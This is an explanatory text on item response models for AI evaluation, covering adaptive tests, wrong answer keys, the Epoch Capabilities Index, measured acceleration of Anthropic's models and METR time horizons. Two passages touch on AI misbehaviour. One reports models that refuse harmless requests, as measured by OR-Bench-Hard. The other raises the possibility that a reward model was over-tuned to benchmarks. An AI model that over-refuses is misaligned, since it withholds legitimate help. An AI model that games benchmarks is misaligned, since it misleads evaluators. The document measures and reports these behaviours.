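Adding a floor improved AIC on only one benchmark, HarmBench, perhaps because its automatic judge was sometimes lenient. Adding a ceiling never helped. On several benchmarks, the four-parameter model fit worse than the three-parameter model. This can't happen if the software finds the best solution, because the two models are identical when every ceiling is 1. The comparison therefore shows that about 170 AI models are too few to estimate a ceiling for each task, not that the tasks have no ceilings.

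The two-parameter model is a sensible default for tasks like these, where most answers are free text. On multiple-choice tests, guessing puts a floor under the chance of a correct answer, and the three-parameter model accounts for it. Li and colleagues compared the two models on five benchmarks. Including the floor clearly helped on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On the other four, the two-parameter model sometimes estimated ability slightly better but often needed much longer tests.

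In the safety study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues count a safe response as a correct answer, so "ability" doesn't mean capability. On HarmBench the safe response is usually a refusal, so a model that refuses every request gets a very high ability estimate. On OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless requests that look harmful, the correct response is to help. Abilities on these two benchmarks have a strong negative correlation, so no single "safety ability" could describe both.

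### Using answer probabilities

A right-or-wrong score doesn't show how close a model came to the correct answer. For some language models, the probability assigned to each option in a multiple-choice question is available. Takayama and Shimizu use the probability of the correct option in the response matrix for these models, and keep the 1 or 0 for the others. The formula for the expected result stays the same.

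In our three-task example, suppose the probabilities of the correct answers were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Right-or-wrong scoring gives a total of 2, partly because it counts the 0.6 as a full success. Adding the probabilities instead gives 1.7, which lowers the maximum-likelihood ability from 0.80 to 0.31.

In simulations, fitting was more efficient with probabilities than with right-or-wrong scores. Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong scores improved the task estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong scores. But adding models with right-or-wrong scores to 100 models with probabilities made the task estimates worse at first, because the method gives the noisier data equal weight.

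These simulations assume that both kinds of data have the same average for a given ability and task. Takayama and Shimizu tested the method on real results for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from two public leaderboards that have 22 models in common. One leaderboard provides probabilities and the other provides right-or-wrong scores. Ability estimates for these models tended to be higher with the right-or-wrong scores. Converting each set of probabilities to the model's most likely answer removed much of the gap in average scores, so the two kinds of data didn't have the same average.

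The method also doesn't work for our agent. The agent browses and writes code before it answers, so no single probability describes its chance of answering correctly.

### How much a task can tell us

In the MMLU results, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions had a fitted slope of zero, so they gave no information about the ability of the models in the study. Only 5 of the 193 high school government and politics questions had a fitted slope of zero.

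The information function measures how much a task tells us about a system of a given ability. In the two-parameter model it is

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P),

where P is the system's chance of success. Information is highest when P is one half, because the result is then hardest to predict. It also grows with the square of the slope:

| Task | Information when θ = b | Information when θ is 2 away from b |
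|---|---|---|
| Slope 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Slope 2 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

A task whose success probability rises steeply with ability provides as much information about a system's ability as four ordinary tasks when its difficulty matches that ability, but less than one ordinary task when it is far too easy or too hard.

The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. To reach a standard error of 0.3, an evaluator needs total information of about 11, which takes at least 45 tasks with slope 1 or 12 tasks with slope 2. These numbers are enough only if every task's difficulty matches the system's ability, and a fixed test can't match every system.

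### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses each task using the results so far. Suppose the evaluator has a bank of tasks with slope 2 and known difficulties, with several tasks at each half-unit of the scale. She starts with a standard normal prior, so her first estimate is 0, and the most informative task has difficulty 0.

| Task | Difficulty | Result | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
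| 1 | 0 | Solved | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Failed | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0 | Solved | 0.38 | 0.52 |

After each result, the evaluator updates the ability estimate, then picks the unused task with the most information at that estimate. She stops when the standard error is small enough or she reaches a limit on the number of tasks. To reduce the standard error from 0.52 to 0.3, she needs at least eight more tasks.

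In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on language models during training, when developers want frequent measurements that take little compute. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to each of six benchmarks, using results from 102 language models. They then tested six other language models, each at 61 to 94 points during training.

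They compared their method with two alternatives that both use a random set of questions. One reports accuracy, and the other converts the results into an ability estimate. The table shows two measures, and lower is better for both. "Rank error" is how far a model's predicted rank on a second benchmark of the same skill is from its actual rank. "Jumpiness" is how much the measurement moves up and down from one point in training to the next.

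| Measure and method | 10 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error: random, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Rank error: random, ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Rank error: adaptive | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Jumpiness: random, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Jumpiness: random, ability | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Jumpiness: adaptive | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

With 100 or more questions, estimating ability accounts for most of the improvement in rank error, and choosing the questions adaptively accounts for most of the improvement in jumpiness. The adaptive test also included fewer questions with wrong answer keys, which tend to have low slopes. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive set. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test at a chosen precision, it took about 20 questions for one model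 early in its training and more than 80 midway through.

Earlier methods give every model the same shortened benchmark. tinyBenchmarks (2024) groups similar questions and picks about 100 representatives, while metabench (2025) filters out uninformative questions. Li and colleagues compared an adaptive test with both methods on results from more than 3,000 language models. They fitted the question parameters on 90% of the models and tested on the rest. The adaptive test picks each question at random from the five most informative, to avoid using the same few every time. Each model answers between 30 and 500 questions, and the test stops when the standard error reaches a threshold, which was 0.1 for the results below. The table shows the average difference between the ability estimates from the short test and the whole benchmark, with the number of questions in brackets.

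| Method | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.167 (100) | 0.103 (100) | 0.240 (100) |
| tinyBenchmarks | 0.204 (100) | 0.145 (97) | 0.198 (97) |
| metabench (main version) | 0.152 (133) | 0.084 (154) | 0.514 (93) |
| Adaptive | 0.155 (70) | 0.064 (48) | 0.157 (41) |

Li and colleagues say that their adaptive test needs up to 90% fewer questions than the full benchmark, but a random sample can also save that many. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a description, has 5,600 questions in their bank, so a random sample of 100 uses 98% fewer. When they used each short test to predict a model's accuracy on the full benchmark, the adaptive test was off by 2.0 percentage points on HellaSwag and the random sample by 2.4. On WinoGrande the errors were 4.8 and 4.9, and on TruthfulQA the random sample did slightly better.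 Compared with a random sample, the adaptive test saves only about half the questions for an equally accurate prediction.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that the advantage of adaptive tests over random ones fades as tests get longer. With about ten tasks, adaptive tests predicted full scores on three safety benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than random tests. With 50 tasks, random tests did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

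The standard errors of an adaptive test can also be too small. A standard error of 0.1 implies an average error of about 0.08, but on WinoGrande and HellaSwag the average error was about twice that. This is probably because adaptive tests tend to select the tasks with the steepest fitted slopes. Those slopes are steep partly by chance, as the AdvBench result showed, so the tasks provide less information than the formula implies.

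Adaptive tests of agents can also be slow, because the evaluator has to wait for each result before choosing the next task. If each task takes an hour, 40 adaptive tasks take 40 hours, whereas 100 random tasks run at the same time take about one hour. Adaptive testing is a better choice when each attempt is expensive but quick.

### Old difficulties and new systems

An evaluator who reuses difficulty estimates from earlier systems assumes that they still hold for the system she is testing. They may not, because different tasks may be hard for the new system. Long multiplication, for example, is difficult for a model working without tools and trivial for one that can run code. The new system may also be stronger than every system in the original fit. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the fit assigns the same maximum difficulty to every task that none of those systems solved. An adaptive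 test will quickly move a stronger system on to those tasks, but the estimates don't separate the hard ones from the nearly impossible ones. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with new results.

Li and colleagues fitted an item response model to the answers of 2,998 AI models released before May 2024 on ARC, a set of school science questions, then tested it on 322 later models. The average error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126 at the strictest stopping threshold, and the error in predicted accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 percentage points. When they instead left the whole Mixtral family of 321 models out of the fitting, the error in ability rose only to 0.091.

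These losses are modest, but the later models came from the same leaderboard as the earlier ones. A current agent with a browser differs from those models much more, and this experiment doesn't show how accurate the old difficulty estimates would be for it. An evaluator can check by giving the new system a random sample of tasks alongside the adaptively chosen ones. If the sample is reasonably large and the system solves 45% of it when its estimated ability predicts 70%, she should refit the difficulties before using them.

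### Finding tasks with wrong answer keys

Item response models can also reveal faulty tasks. On a sound task, stronger systems succeed more often. If the answer key is wrong, they may succeed less often than weaker systems, because they are more likely to give the right answer, which the scorer counts as a failure. Weaker systems may match the wrong key by guessing.

Land and Bikel looked for this pattern in 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Some are multiple-choice questions about science or mathematics, and others ask which of several responses to a prompt is best. They removed questions with tied or invalid majority answers and those on which all the ordinary language models agreed, leaving 19,164. They first estimated the abilities of their 114 models from 16,300 questions on which stronger models tended to do better. Then they held those abilities fixed and fitted each question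 separately.

A low ceiling in the four-parameter model should in principle indicate a wrong answer key, but almost all the fitted ceilings were close to 0 or 1, which made it hard to rank the suspicious questions. The fitting also sometimes settled on a poor solution. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0, where the curve falls as ability rises. They ranked the questions by how much better the falling curve fitted, measured by the average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of each result).

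Suppose four weak models match the answer key half the time and four strong ones never do. With a ceiling of 1, the curve can't fall, so its best fit is a flat 25% for every model, with an average log-likelihood of −0.56. A falling curve can fit 50% for the weak models and almost 0% for the strong ones, with an average of −0.35. The difference of about 0.2 is positive, so the question goes on the list for review.

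The falling curve fitted better for 874 questions. Of the 200 with the largest differences in fit, 95% had wrong answer keys, excluding questions with no clear best answer. For example, on a question about business etiquette in Japan, the response marked as better included the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Some errors came from older datasets that the benchmark builders had reused without checking, and others from automatic rules for deciding which response is better.

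The 95% figure is less certain than it seems, because GPT-5.4 classified which keys were wrong after being given other strong models' arguments for each side. People reviewed only some of the top questions, and they found that GPT-5.4 sometimes classified a key as correct when the question had no clear answer. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, though removing it left the ranking almost unchanged. A much simpler method, counting how often the ten strongest models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%, so most of the signal comes from strong models' disagreement with the key.

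The method can also flag a question whose key is correct. If weak models guess while strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer, the responses show the same pattern as a wrong key would. The method flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions in the fit, although experts had written and checked them. Land and Bikel therefore treat the ranking as a list of questions to review.

The method needs a fairly large set of models. The share of wrong answer keys among the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. An evaluator with only a few systems can still use the idea informally by rereading the tasks that her weaker systems solved and her stronger ones failed before the others.

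Finding wrong answer keys can also expose unusual systems. Six of the 114 models are reward models, which developers use to score other models' responses during training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the keys on 78% of the suspicious questions about which response is best, compared with 38% for its peers. The cause could be contamination or too much tuning to these benchmarks, but Land and Bikel couldn't tell which because the developer hasn't released the model's training data.

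## Combining benchmarks into one index or a profile of abilities

An item response model needs each system's result on each task, but developers often publish only one score per benchmark. An evaluator can still compare systems by treating each benchmark as a single task with its own difficulty and slope. This gives each system one number, and the evaluator has to judge whether one number is enough.

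### Linking benchmarks through shared systems

Suppose three systems have taken two benchmarks between them.

| System | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 73% | 27% |
| C | not tested | 50% |

A and C have no benchmark in common, but we can compare them through B, which took both benchmarks. Psychometricians call this linking. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B's 73% on the easy benchmark puts it one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, which equals A's ability. B's 27% on the hard benchmark puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which equals C's ability. C is therefore two units above A, and we should expect C to score 88% on the easy benchmark.

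We can compare A and C only through B. If B took the easy benchmark with a better harness than A had, and would have scored only 62% with A's, the gap between A and C is 1.5 units. In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the slopes either, so she has seven unknowns: three abilities, two difficulties and two slopes. She can fix two of them by choosing a zero and a unit, but four scores can't determine the other five. She needs several systems that have taken both benchmarks.

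*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so only about one in five of the possible combinations had a score. Epoch AI ran some of these benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up and took the rest from outside sources, which often use different harnesses for different models. The oldest and newest models may share no useful benchmark, because the old ones fail everything on a hard test and the new ones get nearly everything right on an easy one. They can still be compared indirectly, through models released in between.

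### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

In its current methodology, Epoch AI predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. This is the two-parameter model with benchmarks in place of tasks. A benchmark has a shallow slope if its tasks range from very easy to very hard, so that models improve on it gradually.

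Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at index 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at index 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

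The last row is calculated from the formula as 2 ln 4/α. Near the middle of the curve, a gain of ten percentage points corresponds to about five index points on WeirdML but only two on ARC-AGI.

Real scores scatter around these predictions. Epoch describes the scatter with a Beta distribution, the curve we used earlier for success probabilities, because scores also lie between 0 and 1. Each benchmark has its own noise level, s, and the standard deviation around an expected score μ is

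2s√(μ(1 − μ)).

With s = 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 6 points at 90%. In the notation we used for partial pooling, the score's distribution is Beta(κμ, κ(1 − μ)) with κ = 1/(4s²) − 1, which is 24 here. A score is then as noisy as the average of 25 independent attempts, even on a benchmark with thousands of tasks. If s is near 0.1, the centre of Epoch's prior, most of the scatter on a large benchmark can't be luck in individual answers. It probably comes from differences in harness and the particular strengths of each model.

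Epoch includes a model in the index only if at least four of its normalised scores are between 10% and 90%. A score near 0% or 100% shows that a model is far below or above a benchmark's difficulty, but gives little information about how far. Epoch keeps the extreme scores of models that qualify, but moves any below 0.1% or above 99.9% to those limits, because the Beta distribution can't produce an exact 0 or 1.

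The priors on capability and difficulty are flat and very wide, so they have almost no influence. The slopes and noise levels have hierarchical priors, which pool information across benchmarks much as we pooled success rates across task families, so a benchmark with few results gets a slope close to the typical one. Epoch fixes the scale's zero and unit during the fit by constraining the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1.

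The fit produces thousands of samples, each with a value for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch converts each sample to the published scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150:

index = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

For example, *A Rosetta Stone* gives capabilities of 1.60 for the original GPT-4, 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5. GPT-4 is below Sonnet by a quarter of the gap between Sonnet and GPT-5, so this method gives it an index of 125.

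A model's published index is the mean of its converted samples, with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because they are at 130 and 150 in every sample, but Epoch's estimates of their abilities are still uncertain. Uncertainty about the gap between them becomes uncertainty in the other models' indexes. If the fit leaves that gap uncertain by 10%, the index of a model 20 points above GPT-5 is uncertain by about two points for this reason alone.

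### What has changed since the first version

*A Rosetta Stone*, which appeared in December 2025, used the same logistic formula but fitted it in a simpler way.

| | *A Rosetta Stone* | Current methodology |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | Least squares, with a penalty on large values | Bayesian, with a Beta likelihood |
| Noise | Treated as equal everywhere | Differs by benchmark, and shrinks near 0% and 100% |
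| Models included | Scores on more than three benchmarks | At least four scores between 10% and 90% |
| Scale | WinoGrande has difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Two anchor models, at 130 and 150 |
| Uncertainty | How far a value can move before the fit gets 5% worse | 90% credible interval |

(The public index already used a rescaled version of the paper's units.)

The new inclusion rule is stricter. A model with scores of 2%, 50%, 60%, 95% and 98% would have qualified under the old rule, but only two of its scores count towards the new one. The new noise formula also gives more weight to small prediction errors near the top of a benchmark. With s = 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at 50% but only 4.4 at 95%, so a score three points below the prediction is more unusual at 95%.

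This makes faulty tasks more of a problem, because the formula assumes scores can approach 100%. Suppose 4% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, so a system that would otherwise score 99% scores 95%. If the benchmark's slope is 0.21, the formula places the system only 14 points above the benchmark's difficulty instead of 22. Results from other benchmarks will raise the estimate again only if some of those benchmarks are still hard enough to be informative.

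New benchmarks have the opposite problem. *A Rosetta Stone* warns that their estimated difficulties are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet and most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. The estimates should improve as stronger models take these benchmarks.

### What an index point means

Epoch defines an index point as a twentieth of the gap between two models, and that gap depends on the benchmarks in the data, the shape of the curve and the priors. Splitting a benchmark into two halves, for example, makes it count twice in the fit, although no model has answered a new question. *A Rosetta Stone* acknowledges this, and adds that its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A claim such as "progress has doubled" may therefore reflect how the scale was built rather than a change in the systems.

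Changing the anchors multiplies every gap by the same factor, so the ratio of two growth rates stays the same. An uneven scale can change that ratio. Suppose the newest benchmarks have a true slope of 0.15, but the fit estimates it at 0.10 because few models have taken them. A rise from 20% to 80% on one of these benchmarks will then look like 28 index points instead of 18. If recent models differ mainly on these benchmarks, steady progress will look like a 50% acceleration.

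The same progress can look different on two scales, even if neither has such errors. *A Rosetta Stone* finds that a steady rise in its capability score corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizon. Neither shape is more correct, so progress can be called steady only relative to a particular scale.

The logistic formula gives equal steps on the index a definite meaning. A gain of ten points multiplies a model's odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2.2 on WeirdML, whatever level it starts from. An evaluator can test the formula by checking its predictions of scores, which should be poor if the formula is wrong. In *A Rosetta Stone*, the predictions explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

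The capability score also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. A badly distorted scale would be unlikely to correlate this strongly with the time horizon, although part of the correlation exists only because both measures rise over time.

I think this reply is enough for rankings and for broad comparisons, such as which of two years saw more progress.

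For a claim about the exact ratio between two growth rates, the evaluator should also repeat the analysis with other benchmarks and other curves to see whether the ratio changes.

### Claims that progress has sped up

People often use the index to judge whether AI progress is accelerating. *A Rosetta Stone* fitted a line with one bend to the best models' scores over time and found that the growth rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. The new rate is 1.95 times the old one, just under the paper's threshold of two for declaring an acceleration.

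The same method also finds accelerations in simulated data where progress is steady. It did so 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. *A Rosetta Stone* therefore recommends using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Progress may also follow a shape other than a bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares seven shapes, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several curves that steepen gradually.

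Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, called AECI. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and has only sparse links to Epoch's public scores. A point on Anthropic's scale therefore isn't directly comparable with a point on Epoch's.

*Over eight months of progress in two* compares the growth rates Anthropic published when it released Mythos Preview in April 2026, which vary with where the bend in the trend line is placed. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second increase is based on only two months of releases, so one unusually strong model can account for most of it.

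For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and could see scores for its unreleased models. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

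Other ways of analysing similar data give different figures. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports how METR's estimate changed with the choice of analysis, and what happened when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was lower than METR's because METR added newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with a sudden jump at Mythos followed by a new slope.

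| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's estimate with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| A jump at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 times |

All of these are above 1, so the evidence that Anthropic's scores have risen faster is fairly good. The size of the increase is much less certain, because the main interval doesn't account for uncertainty about which analysis to use.

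A jump and a steeper slope can be hard to tell apart over one year, but they lead to different forecasts. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one model adds a single jump of eight points. The index rises by 23 points that year, which looks like growth 1.5 times as fast. If the slope hasn't changed, it will rise by only 15 points the next year. The unreleased models help distinguish the two cases because they extend the line beyond Mythos. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training ended between July and October 2026. thezvi argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in slope, but that the newer internal ones rule this out.

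Infobae reports two of METR's reasons why its figure might mislead. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, similarly warn that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are hard to define. The figure for all developers is lower, which raises further doubts. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

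Readers also can't check the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR discloses this and says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

An index also can't show why growth sped up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests instead that Anthropic may have got a boost from large-scale training in reasoning a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores had a similar bend in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's didn't. This explanation would fit the smaller acceleration across all developers, but the public data aren't enough to tell whether it's right.

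The answer affects decisions. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### Is one number enough?

Using a single index means assuming that, apart from noise, a model that is better on one benchmark is better on all of them. *A Rosetta Stone* calls this a simplification and shows where it fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Gemini models do better.

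An earlier analysis of nearly the same data used principal components analysis to find the main patterns of difference between models. The first pattern corresponded roughly to the index. The second, which the analyst called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Together, the two explained most of the variation in scores.

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tested the assumption on a single benchmark. They fitted a statistical model with two abilities, one for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and one for everything else, to the answers of 1,000 open-weights models to all 14,042 MMLU questions. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.965, and the posterior had no mass above 0.99.

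So the two abilities are only slightly distinct. The two-ability model also predicted held-out answers better than a one-ability model, by a margin far larger than chance would produce. But the improvement in log-likelihood averaged only 0.0003 per answer over about 700,000 answers. With this much data, an evaluator can detect a difference far too small to matter for most purposes.

The choice between one index and a profile can matter for particular models. Paquin and Jain found that 83.5% of the models they studied had STEM and non-STEM abilities within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. Qwen2-72B was one of the exceptions, with a STEM ability 0.88 standard deviations above its non-STEM ability.

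The rankings changed more than the correlation might suggest. Of the 50 best models on MMLU overall, 11 were outside the top 50 on STEM questions. Paquin and Jain present this 22% as a drawback of picking a model for technical work by its overall score. But STEM questions make up less than a quarter of MMLU, so a STEM ranking is noisier than an overall one. Ranking models on a random set of questions of the same size displaced 14.4% of the top 50, and ranking them on a matched random set of whole subjects displaced 22.4%. The changed ranking therefore isn't evidence of a separate STEM ability, as Paquin and Jain acknowledge.

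One proposal is to report separate scores for factual recall and reasoning, based on features of each question's text such as the depth of its logical structure. The case for these particular scores is weak, because the nine text features together explained only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. Scores on STEM subjects aren't a good substitute for a reasoning score either, since college biology requires a lot of recall and formal logic counts as non-STEM.

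### Models with several abilities

A multidimensional item response model gives each system several abilities and each task a slope for each one. With two abilities, the chance of success is

σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d),

where d makes the task harder. Suppose that system A has abilities of 2 in coding and 0 in vision, that system B has the reverse, and that d = 1 for every task.

| Task | Slopes (coding, vision) | A | B |
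|---|---|---|---|
| Coding only | 1, 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Vision only | 0, 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Mixed | 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

A single index would treat these systems as equal and predict a 50% success rate for both on every task. The formula is compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability can offset weakness in the other. If a task needs both abilities, the product of two success probabilities, one for each ability, is a better model.

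The evaluator can decide in advance which tasks depend on which ability, as Paquin and Jain did, and the data can then show that her grouping is wrong. Or she can let the computer estimate the slopes, but then she has to interpret the results herself. Different pairs of abilities can give the same predictions. For example, "coding" and "vision" would work just as well as "average ability" and "coding minus vision", so the data can't confirm the names.

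A model-item interaction map doesn't require her to name the abilities at all. It starts with one ability per system and one difficulty per task, then places every system and task as a point on a plane. The chance of success is

σ(θ − b − γ × distance),

where γ sets how much distance matters. Suppose a system's ability is one unit above the difficulty of two tasks, and γ is 1. If one task is 0.5 units away from it on the map, its chance of success is 62%. If the other is two units away, its chance is 27%. The evaluator can then read the tasks close to a system and look for what they have in common. Only the distances have meaning, since rotating the whole map changes no prediction. With few systems, the positions are uncertain, and some clusters will be accidental.

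Extra dimensions can also come from the scoring rule. Weak models can't fall much below the 25% they get by guessing, so their accuracy has less room to drop as questions get harder. Paquin and Jain measured how each model's accuracy on STEM questions changed as the reasoning got deeper. This change had a correlation of −0.77 with ability, meaning that accuracy tended to fall more for stronger models. Simulated data with guessing and no real effect gave a correlation of −0.90. When Paquin and Jain included guessing in their statistical model, a real effect remained, but it was very small.

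### Profiles with human baselines

The axes of a profile need a common reference point. If each axis is scaled to the average system, a high score on one means only that most other systems are worse at it. Human results can provide a reference point that doesn't change with each new release. For example, a profile could report how far a system is above or below skilled workers on each axis.

Suppose skilled workers attempt the same kinds of task as our agent. The agent's chances of success below are the flat-prior estimates from earlier, and the last column is the difference in log-odds.

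| Task family | Agent | Skilled workers | Agent minus workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair | 83% | 70% | +0.8 |
| Data analysis | 58% | 60% | −0.1 |
| Web research | 42% | 90% | −2.5 |
| Form filling | 80% | 95% | −1.6 |

Form filling is the agent's second-best task family by success rate but its second-worst compared with people, who find forms easy. This difference is very uncertain because the agent has attempted only three forms. The comparison also depends on who the people are and how much time they have. For example, office workers and programmers would give very different baselines for code repair.

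In profiles based on task demands, like those of Zhou and colleagues, each level describes what a task requires, so the scale doesn't depend on any group of people or systems.

### When to report a subscore

A subscore is worth reporting when it predicts how systems will do on new tasks of its kind better than their overall scores do. Psychometricians express this with reliability, the share of the variation between systems' scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. If r_sub and r_all are the reliabilities of the subscore and the overall score, and ρ is now the correlation between the two underlying abilities, the evaluator should report the subscore if

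r_sub > ρ² × r_all.

Suppose a family has ten tasks and its subscore has a reliability of 0.5, while the overall score has a reliability of 0.8. If ρ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.65, so the overall score is a better guide to this family than its own subscore. If ρ is 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.39, and the subscore is worth reporting. Increasing the family to 40 tasks would raise the subscore's reliability to 0.8, which is high enough to justify reporting it in both cases.

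For MMLU, STEM ability correlates at about 0.98 with the overall score, which includes the STEM questions. (This assumes that both abilities vary equally between models.) A STEM subscore therefore needs a reliability above roughly 0.96. The full set of 3,153 STEM questions can probably reach that for models as varied as those in the audit, but a sample of 100 probably can't.

An evaluator who doesn't want to estimate reliabilities can test the rule directly, as long as she has results from a good number of systems:

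1. Split the family's tasks into two random halves.
2. Predict each system's score on the second half from its score on the first.
3. Predict it again from the system's overall score, leaving out the second half.
4. Repeat with other splits, and report the subscore if the first prediction is usually better.

She should fit both predictions on some systems and test them on others. A combination of the two scores will often predict best, which is the idea behind partial pooling.

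The rule tests only whether a subscore adds information, but some decisions require a subscore even when it fails that test. The firm whose work is four-fifths web research needs an estimate for web research, even if that estimate is pooled and has a wide interval. For the same reason, an evaluator checking a dangerous skill should report it separately.

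## Expressing ability as the length of tasks a system can complete

A reader can't tell from an index score of 150 what kind of work a system can do. METR's time horizon expresses ability in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task.

### Human time as the difficulty scale

METR predicts a system's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

P = σ(β(log h − log t)),

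where h is the system's 50% time horizon and β is its slope. This is the two-parameter item response model with two changes. The task's difficulty, log t, comes from timing people rather than from other systems' results, and the slope belongs to the system rather than the task. Each system's curve therefore depends only on its own results, so an evaluator with a single agent can calculate a horizon if she knows how long people take on her tasks.

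The table shows the predicted chance of success for two systems that both have a horizon of four hours.

| Human time | Slope 1 | Slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.6% | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% |

The system with the shallower slope is less reliable on short tasks and more successful on very long ones. To find the horizon at another success rate p, the evaluator solves the formula for t:

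p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For a success probability of p = 0.8, the time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. If the 50% horizon is four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour with a slope of 1 and about 24 minutes with a slope of 0.6.

At a 99% success rate, the same two systems have horizons of 2.4 minutes and 7 seconds, respectively. METR doesn't report horizons at this level. Its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks its measurements, explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

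### How METR fits the curve

Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families. The tasks take people from about a second to more than 20 hours, and most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each system typically attempts each task six to eight times, and a program scores the results.

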